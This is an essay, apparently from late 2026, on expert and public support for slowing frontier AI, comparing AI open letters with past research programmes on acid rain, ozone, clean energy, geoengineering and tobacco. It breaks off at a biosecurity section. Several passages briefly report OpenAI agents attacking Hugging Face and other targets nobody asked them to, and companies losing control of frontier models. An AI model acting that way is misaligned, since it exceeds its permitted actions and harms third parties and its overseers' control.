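More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress, so the new result may suggest that many researchers changed their minds.

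The original survey has not turned up, so it is unclear who ran it, how many researchers responded or what question they answered. Such details can change the result a lot. In the AI Impacts survey, 27% chose the current speed. If a new survey left out that option and half of those people chose "slow down" instead, support for slowing would rise from 35% to 48% without anyone changing their mind. The phrase "frontier AI development" could raise it further, since some researchers might want to slow down the most powerful systems but speed up AI for medicine.

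There is better evidence that opinion has changed among people at the leading companies, although it comes from public statements rather than a survey. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for tools to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same week because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI.

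Many of these people want everyone to slow down together, not just their own company. AI Impacts asked about a change that affected all projects equally, so the same people could express less support for slowing down in a survey that didn't specify this.

These changes fit the timeline explanation, since many people have also brought their forecasts forward. In November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, Mowshowitz collected such revisions, along with the views of many sceptics. But people also had new reasons to think AI dangerous, such as the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Since timelines shortened at the same time as expected danger rose, we can't tell from the change in opinion which made people want to slow down.

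Many of the national security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology also said they had needed to update their predictions in the preceding months. The survey closed before any of the incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure those incidents would have influenced the results.

### How the public compares

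Americans are less divided about pace than AI researchers were in 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right and 8% think it is too slow.

The AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, asked people to judge the speed of AI development so far, whereas AI Impacts asked about the next five years. Someone could think AI has developed too fast and still oppose slowing it down now, perhaps because of China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development, though not stop it. These polls also came after three years of rapid progress since the AI Impacts survey, so the gap between the public and researchers may have narrowed.

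The public's reasons have little to do with when AGI will arrive. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, which would not require AGI.

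## What experts have signed on research and on pace

Survey respondents answer in private, but people who sign a public statement back a particular text, usually under their own name, and critics can hold them to it later. Since 2023, AI experts have signed several statements about the dangers of AI, only some of which included a demand for slower progress. The lists of signatories therefore show who stopped signing when the demand became stricter.

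### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They also asked for public funding of technical safety research, which most AI researchers supported in the survey that autumn.

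More than 30,000 people signed the letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, they included top researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leaders of AI companies except Elon Musk. Musk had set up an AI company, xAI, that month, so a pause would have given him time to catch up with OpenAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that he disagreed with the letter's premise. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. None of the leading laboratories paused.

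Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that called reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and experts. Bengio and Russell, who had wanted the pause, signed as well. The statement contains no request about pace or even research, so people who disagreed about both could accept it.

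In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They did not mention slowing AI development. Of all these texts, the declaration comes closest to the survey result on safety research, although diplomats negotiated it and it represents governments rather than experts.

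Even a vaguely worded declaration can fail to win support. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris, though it would not have limited the pace of AI either.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, this time with a statement about superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

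- there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably";
- there is "strong public buy-in".

The condition about scientific consensus makes the pace of development depend on the results of safety research. A company could not meet it just by hiring more safety researchers, because other scientists would have to find their results convincing. Research cannot meet the condition about the public, because people could refuse superintelligence for fear of losing their jobs even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

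Although this statement is much more specific than the one from May 2023, signatories could still disagree about how long the ban should last. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in five years could sign it, and so could someone at MIRI who expects the work to take generations. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after publication and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* names Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind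 did not sign.

| Statement | Request on pace | Signatories | Heads of the three leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Six-month pause above GPT-4's level | More than 30,000 people | Did not sign |
| May 2023 sentence | None | Hundreds of experts | All signed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | 28 countries and the EU | Only governments could sign |
| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 50,000 people | Did not sign |
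| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | 1,386 company employees | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

The two strictest texts have by far the most signatures, probably because anyone could sign them online and many members of the public want AI to slow down. But the people who would have had to stop work signed only vaguer statements that left them free to continue. Their signatures matter more for whether a slowdown happens.

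### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

By 19 September 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

The signatories say AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might improve faster than people can understand or control them. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" for better oversight and security. But competition, they say, stops any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist yet.

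The signatories asked for groundwork, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as something for use "if it ever becomes necessary", and OpenAI's endorsement, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, puts that need "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz thinks the wording allowed so many people to sign. The letter leaves intervention for later and uses the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause".

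The request is also narrower than the survey question on pace, because it concerns the automation of AI research rather than AI progress in general. A researcher who wants faster progress in AI for medicine could therefore sign it without contradiction.

The signatories were unusually senior and included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, several of Anthropic's founders, and Google's head of AI safety. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, apparently signed after publication, since neither is among the leading names in a copy of the statement from 29 July. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that staff of Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed.

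The statement already had 1,134 signatories when it was published on 28 July, 82% of the September total. Of these, 267 withheld their names, although *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The slow growth after July suggests that the organisers had reached most of the willing employees before publication, or that they stopped recruiting.

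About a hundred signatories added personal comments, which show that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines was far more reserved. He signed to help establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and wanted companies to start designing these voluntarily. Sutskever warned that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an American-backed effort was essential to the liberties of the free world, a reason Chinese officials would be unlikely to share.

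Companies also disagreed that July about policy on open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison compares *Pacing the Frontier* with another open letter from the same month, which defended open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign the second letter. Limits on a few large companies are less effective when anyone can continue developing a powerful open-weight model, and nobody has shown that pacing tools could work under those conditions.

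### Whether asking for tools is a step towards a slower pace

The July statement asks for research that is meant to make a slowdown possible. People who disagree about the right pace can support this request, as they could support more safety research in the survey, but its purpose changes what they give up by signing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developing the tools costs $1 billion and that lacking them in an emergency would cost society $500 billion. Someone who puts the chance of such an emergency at 50% should value the tools at $250 billion, and someone who puts it at 1% should still value them at $5 billion. Both should pay, as people do for fire insurance. The argument from robustness works well here because the request makes sense to anyone who puts the chance above 0.2%.

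It works less well for people who think slowing down would be a mistake. Once inspectors can verify how much computing power each company uses, governments will find it easier to restrict that use, even when there is no emergency. Opponents of slower progress therefore have a reason to oppose the tools, though they could support interpretability research without that worry. So unlike survey respondents who ticked "more", the July signatories accepted that slowing down might be right and that the lack of a method was a problem.

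What they left out is a trigger. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme that has one:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
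5. Work resumes once the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

Developers who joined this scheme would know in advance what would make them stop, although they would still have to agree on which tests count as failures. Supporters of the July statement could agree to build the tools but never agree that the time had come to use them. Gao presumably thinks that time has already come, while OpenAI placed it in the future. But many senior signatories would probably not have signed a statement that included a trigger, and companies could not have trusted one another to respect one without verification methods.

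The July statement is a small but real step. It replaced the question of whether AI should slow down, on which these experts disagreed, with the question of what it would take to be able to slow it down, which engineers and diplomats can work on.

### What Amodei proposed, and what Altman accepted

At least one signatory called for a slowdown without waiting for the tools. On 12 September, less than seven weeks after the statement appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He had become convinced that "investing in risk prevention" was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He had previously relied on the argument that research and pace are separate questions, and here he reversed it.

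Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

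He also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when the question was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer researchers an almost endless supply of insights, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

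This explanation fits the earlier argument that a pause helps most once a model worth studying exists. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since it implies the company was right not to pause while catching up with OpenAI.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have at banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

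Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, who do not slow anything down but do make later promises easier to check, so they were one of the governance tools the July signatories wanted. Joint limits are legally harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. Anthropic did not delay its own training until the end of November.

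Musk and Altman both publicly agreed with Amodei that day, and Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counts all three as calling for a global slowdown. Altman's reply was more limited. In the text reproduced on Manton Reece's blog, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He then called the commitment to independent evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". He was promising to let evaluators in, though the rest of Constantin's headline, "and says OpenAI will do the same", is easy to read as a promise to slow down. Altman did not specify a speed, a date or a model that OpenAI would delay.

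Days before that promise, Axios reported, the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Voluntary access for evaluators would give OpenAI more control over the terms than a law would. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further than Altman the week before, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

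Others agreed with Amodei about the problem but objected that the solution came from him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. People who agree that AI should slow down therefore still have to agree on who should decide the pace.

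### Replies from Washington and Beijing

The July statement asked the US government for help, but the government has shown little interest in slowing down. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that China would not pause, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". President Trump made a similar argument the day after the essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", though he accepted some need for regulation.

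Bessent and the July signatories agree that nobody can safely slow down alone. Bessent concludes that the United States must keep going, while the signatories conclude that countries need a way to slow down together. The signatories have the stronger argument, because the danger of slowing down alone is no reason to reject a joint slowdown. Bessent could reply that China would cheat, but that is again a reason to fund verification research.

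David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected on different grounds, saying of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of government approval.

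Liability could work for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for a catastrophe because no company could pay for damage on that scale. It also does nothing to reduce the fear of falling behind a rival.

In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that its threshold, models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would eventually cover much smaller companies. But when leaders of the biggest AI companies called for limits again in early December, he described Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises that exchange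 and reports that OpenAI's leaders now want companies to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems.

That is a substantial change from OpenAI's position in July. Like the October 2025 statement, it would make the pace depend on research, but it would not require public consent.

**China objected mainly to the terms of cooperation.** Amodei had written in his essay that global pacing requires cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as replying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

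In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power. Defenders of the chip restrictions can answer that a smaller Chinese industry makes a slowdown safer for America. But Chinese leaders might suspect for the same reason that the slowdown is meant to keep them behind.

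Guo's reported answer leaves open whether China would slow down if the United States did too. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two presidents, who met in Washington on 25 September, agreed on a channel for AI incidents. According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi offered to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. But the US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). An incident channel could help avoid a misunderstanding after an accident, but it is much less than the international effort the July signatories wanted. Bessent's claim that China would not pause remains untested, since nobody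 seems to have proposed a joint pause at the meeting.

### Following the same people from one statement to the next

People choose whether to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what experts in general think. In the 2023 survey, about a third of AI researchers preferred slower progress. In a profession of 100,000, the same share could fill a list of 30,000 names even if everyone else disagreed. People may also not sign because they never saw the text, dislike one word in it, or worry about their employer.

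Following the same people across several statements is more informative. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the sentence about extinction but neither the pause letter nor the call to prohibit superintelligence. A general reluctance to sign statements can't explain this, since they signed one. We would expect this pattern if they supported safety as long as it required little sacrifice from them.

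Amodei's change of position is harder to explain that way. If he had only wanted credit for caring about safety, the July statement, which he had already signed, would have been enough. His own account fits the argument from robustness better, because he supported safety research throughout and came to want a slower pace once he thought it would help that research. Anthropic's rise from follower to leader is another possible explanation, since a slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve a lead. If Anthropic fell behind and Amodei still wanted everyone to slow down, that would favor his own account.

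The view that research delays the decision on pace fits the years after 2023 fairly well. Company leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and governments set up research networks, but the race continued. The view fits 2026 less well. Amodei's essay takes its central phrase from the July statement and links to it, so in his case an agreement to develop tools came before a call to slow down and probably made that call easier to write.

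The Trump administration's objections also count against this view. Officials cited the race with China or called the fears exaggerated. If calls for research had taken the place of a decision to slow down, officials might have argued instead that researchers were already dealing with the problem.

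## Climate and acid rain: research as preparation and as delay

Long before anyone proposed slowing AI down, politicians who could not agree on limits to pollution agreed to pay for research on it. Enough time has passed to see when governments adopted limits and how much the research influenced them.

### Acid rain in the United States

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can fall with the rain hundreds of miles away. By the late 1970s, many people in the northeastern United States and Canada blamed this acid rain for dying fish and damaged forests. Limits on emissions would be expensive, and scientists did not know how bad the damage was.

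Congress responded with the Acid Precipitation Act of 1980, which set up a ten-year research programme. One stated purpose was to act on the results by limiting emissions where necessary. But under a later clause, the Act gave no agency any new power to regulate and set no new criteria for regulation, so no one was obliged to act on the findings.

The programme's annual spending rose from about $17 million in 1982 to about $85 million in 1987, according to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), an audit for Congress. In his 1984 State of the Union address, President Reagan had proposed doubling the research budget, along with some work on restoring lakes and on cleaner technology. *More of the same on acid rain*, an article in BioScience, describes the policy as twice the money for research "but no controls".

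In January 1986, Reagan's own envoy on acid rain, Drew Lewis, said "We can't keep studying this thing to death," as quoted in Time's *Acid Rain Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. He recommended spending $5 billion on ways to burn coal more cleanly, and Reagan promised to consider it carefully.

The researchers were supposed to advise Congress on what to do. GAO found that their annual reports contained no policy recommendations, because programme officials thought the science was still too uncertain. Their first overall assessment, due in 1985, had not appeared when GAO reported in April 1987. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how a new director moved the programme away from economic and policy analysis towards natural science. The programme never produced the assessments planned for 1987 and 1989.

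In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The research came first, but there is little sign that it determined the law. The economist Milton Russell, who chaired the research programme's oversight board, concluded that the programme's influence on the legislation was "virtually nil", according to the abstract of Russell's *NAPAP*. According to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, officials chose the 10 million ton target by looking for the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive. They also wanted a number large enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour one of Bush's campaign pledges. Nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different targets.

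The findings might even have supported a weaker law. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reports that, after ten years and $500 million of research, the researchers attributed most of the acidification to industrial pollution but found only 4% of the sampled lakes acidic and no evidence of harm to crops.

Other accounts are more favourable. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presents the programme as a model of cooperation between science and government, and EPA, the federal environmental agency, credits its scientists with supporting the policy that followed. Reason's summary appeared in June 1990, five months before Bush signed the law, so legislators could have known the main findings even though the final assessment came too late for their debate. The research probably made it harder to deny that power stations were responsible, but the timing of the limits depended more on the new president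 than on any finding.

It is also unclear whether the research caused the delay. Reagan opposed controls anyway, and in two successive Congresses the responsible House committee could not agree on any changes to the Clean Air Act, for several reasons besides acid rain. The programme gave opponents a respectable reason to wait, but they might well have delayed controls without it.

Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that the limits eventually brought benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, at a cost of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit was to human health, because people breathed in fewer fine sulphate particles. Congress had listed public health among its concerns, but the programme had concentrated on lakes, forests and buildings. Even the lowest net benefit, $57 billion a year, is more than a hundred times what the decade of research cost. Limits would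 have brought less than that in their early years, but waiting ten years for better information still seems to have cost more than it was worth.

### The ozone law

Congress had handled a similar problem differently three years before the acid rain act. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The science was uncertain, and Congress paid for research here too. But in 1977 it also required EPA to regulate any substance whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

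Pielke and Betsill show the effect of that sentence after an administration hostile to regulation took office. In October 1980 EPA had acknowledged the danger of CFCs and called for a freeze on production. Under Reagan it took no further action. Two members of Congress tried and failed to remove the requirement to regulate and leave EPA with only research. EPA considered withdrawing its 1980 notice, and some of its scientists resisted. In 1984 an environmental group sued the agency for breaking the 1977 law, and in the settlement EPA agreed to support international talks. Those talks led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut CFC production by half. Pielke and Betsill think that without the 1977 law the administration could plausibly have gone on saying the science was incomplete.

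Ozone was in some ways an easier problem than acid rain, since only a few companies made CFCs and they developed substitutes. But an international scientific assessment from 1985 also helped break ten years of deadlock, according to the National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments*. The treaty then required new assessments in time for its members' meetings, so the findings reached people who were about to make a decision.

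### Clean energy research

In June 2001 President George W. Bush called the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries, "fatally flawed" (*Remarks on Global Climate Change*, 2001). *Bush Turns His Back on Global Warming Treaty* (Los Angeles Times) reports that he announced money for new technology and wanted more scientific research before the world settled on a strategy. Steven Nadel of the energy-efficiency group ACEEE replied that it was time for "real solutions rather than more research".

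Four years later the United States formed a partnership on cleaner technology with Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The White House's *President Bush and the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development* (2005) describes its basis as "voluntary practical measures", and CBS News reported that it bound no country to specific emission cuts. Its members said it would complement Kyoto, according to *Asia-Pacific pact members launch clean energy fund*. That was true for Japan, which had accepted a binding Kyoto target, but the United States and Australia had refused to ratify the treaty and so had no international limits for the partnership to complement.

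The government also put only modest sums into the technology it preferred to limits. A State Department leaflet, *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development*, puts the proposed American contribution for 2007 at $52 million. GAO found that the Department of Energy's budget for energy research had fallen by 92% after inflation between 1978 and 1998, from $6 billion to $505 million, and had since recovered to only $1.4 billion. Still, the preference for research did not cause America's rejection of Kyoto, since the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any such treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

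The most ambitious research pledge was Mission Innovation, which twenty countries launched at the Paris climate conference in 2015. They promised to try to double their spending on clean energy research in five years. Mission Innovation (2016) put the goal for its members, which by then included the European Union, at about $30 billion a year, up from $15 billion.

| Who counted | What they counted | Increase | Members that doubled |
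|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Innovation | Research areas chosen by 18 members | 60% over four years | 5 |
| ITIF | All public clean energy research in 19 countries and the EU | 27% from 2015 to 2020 | 1 |

The first row comes from Mission Innovation (2021). The second comes from the spending table in *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) by ITIF, an American think tank that had campaigned for the doubling. ITIF's headline figure is a rise of only 16%, but it averages the members' percentage changes, so Chile's $13 million budget counts as much as America's $6.9 billion.

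The two counts differ even for individual countries. Mission Innovation lists Chile and Norway among those that doubled their spending, but ITIF's table shows that Chile's fell by half and Norway's barely changed. Members chose which research to include, and several left out nuclear power and carbon capture. ITIF had no figures for China, which accounted for almost 40% of the increase Mission Innovation reported. The members as a group fell well short of doubling their spending on either count.

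University of Cambridge researchers and their colleagues found that the pledge raised spending for at least three years, and that governments cited it as the reason in their documents. They also found that competition from China had pushed other countries to spend more on clean energy research. This rivalry helped because the winner could sell solar panels and batteries. AI companies, however, compete mainly on what their models can do, and safety research often adds little to that.

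Mission Innovation complemented emission cuts more clearly than the 2005 partnership, because nearly every country also submitted an emissions plan under the Paris Agreement. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) argues that governments need both research and a price on carbon. Research can also make emission limits cheaper to meet later. IEA's *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape* (2026) credits early public funding with helping to make lithium-ion batteries possible. But Mission Innovation dropped its doubling target when its second phase began in 2021, and IEA estimates that public spending on energy research of all kinds fell by 2% in 2025, to $55 billion.

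### Solar geoengineering, where the research is in dispute

Hardly anyone thought studying lakes or batteries was dangerous, but more people have worried about research on solar geoengineering. This means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. It could work within a few years, but it would not remove carbon dioxide, so people might have to keep spraying for generations.

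In March 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended a federal research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. The committee wanted the research to accompany emission cuts, with strict limits on outdoor experiments. It also asked for "exit ramps", conditions under which the government would end the research, for example if the risks proved unacceptable.

In January 2022 Frank Biermann of Utrecht University and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement instead. Governments would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or promote it in international bodies. They could still pay for ordinary climate science. Hundreds of academics have signed in support. They argue that no existing institution could fairly decide how much to cool the planet, and that research makes deployment more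 likely by creating experts and companies with an interest in it. They also fear that governments would use the prospect of a quick remedy to put off cutting emissions.

Supporters of research reply that a government facing deadly heat might start spraying anyway, so it should know beforehand what would happen. There is some evidence against the fear about emissions. In a German experiment published in 2016, people who had read about spraying particles bought slightly more carbon offsets than people who had not. But that is weak evidence about governments, which have far more to gain from an excuse to delay.

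The opponents have stopped some experiments. In 2021 Harvard researchers cancelled a test flight over Sweden after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people there. The researchers ended the project in 2024. That year governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to set up an expert group on the subject. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather or climate.

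But research has continued elsewhere. A British government agency committed about £57 million in 2025, some of it for small outdoor experiments, and that October the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop particles and ways of spraying them. So stopping public projects does not stop the technology, and may leave more of the work to companies that hope to sell it.

Of the four cases, this one most closely resembles the worry that safety research speeds up AI. Engineers who work out how to spray particles make it easier for someone to spray them, whereas a study of lakes could not cause acid rain.

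### Tobacco companies and their research

In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into tobacco and health and set up a committee to run it.

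Over four decades the committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on sound work by good university scientists. The historian Allan Brandt has shown that the companies also wanted to persuade the public that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question. Many of the grants paid for basic biology that could not settle that question, and the companies' lawyers chose some projects to use in court.

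The tobacco companies knew more than they admitted. A chemist at R. J. Reynolds surveyed the evidence in 1953 and concluded that it pointed to cigarettes as a cause of cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

In 1954 a Philip Morris executive said the company would go out of business the next day if it knew that its product was harmful. The promise was worthless because the company itself decided whether harm had been shown.

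The signs of bad faith were that the tobacco companies controlled the money and that no result could make them stop selling cigarettes. A legislator who looked only at the quality of the science would have missed them, because the grants went to respected researchers doing useful work.

### Three marks of preparation

Research was more likely to prepare for a decision than to delay one when it had a deadline, a rule for acting on the results, and funding independent of the people who stood to lose from action.

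| Case | Deadline | Rule for acting on results | Who controlled the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain, 1980 | Ten years | None | Federal agencies, mostly under a president who opposed limits |
| Ozone, 1977 | None at first, later the treaty's meetings | Regulate if harm is reasonably likely | Several agencies, later many countries |
| Mission Innovation, 2015 | Five years, for spending only | None | Each government |
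| Geoengineering proposal, 2021 | Five years of funding | Only for ending the research | Federal agencies |
| Tobacco, 1954 | None | A promise the companies judged themselves | The companies |

The rule for acting on results probably mattered most. The Reagan administration resisted limits on both CFCs and sulphur dioxide while the science on each was still uncertain, but only the ozone law let anyone sue the government for failing to act. This compares only two cases, and limiting CFCs was also easier economically, which must explain part of the difference.

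Deadlines alone had less effect. The acid rain programme missed the deadline for its first assessment and faced no penalty. The final deadline did have some influence. Living on the Real World's *Remembering Jim Mahoney* reports that the programme's last director turned down extra time because he thought it important to finish on schedule.

Research needs more than public money to be independent. The acid rain programme was publicly funded but answered to an administration that did not want limits. EPA's scientists helped save the ozone rule because they were willing to resist their own agency.

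The 70% of AI researchers who wanted more safety research were not asked about any of these conditions. OpenAI's superalignment team had a four-year deadline, but the company announced no rule for what it would do if the team failed. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has a rule for when the ban it calls for would end, but there is no agreed judge of whether that rule has been met.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

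Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet and that more warming will do more harm. Someone who asks for more research before cutting emissions is therefore delaying action on a well-established danger. AI experts disagree about whether the danger from AI is large or very small, so a call for more research is more likely to be sincere, and the results could change more minds.

In this respect AI today is more like ozone in 1977 than like climate change now. Congress wrote its rule before scientists knew how serious the damage would be, and in 1982 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the threat. A government can decide in advance how to respond to a danger even when it is uncertain how large the danger is.

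A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects people to lose control of AI if companies keep racing, would say that harm is already reasonably likely, while a researcher who puts the risk near zero might never say so. Ozone scientists eventually had a common measure, the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, and could show how each proposed policy would change it. AI researchers can measure how well a model hacks computers, but they have no single measure of how close it is to escaping human control.

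The consequences of acting late also differ. Acid rain did its damage gradually, so a law passed after ten years of research could still prevent most future harm. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, no later law would help. A ten-year research programme that began now would finish at the end of 2036, more than three years after the median date by which AI safety leaders expected AI to be able to do most jobs.

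## Biosecurity: when scientists agreed to stop and when they did not

Biologists have sometimes agreed to hold back their own work as well as to study its dangers. In 1974 they put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Fifty years later, a group of scientists argued that nobody should build a kind of bacterium that some of them had been trying to build. But virologists have disagreed since 2011 about experiments that can make viruses more dangerous.

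### Recombinant DNA

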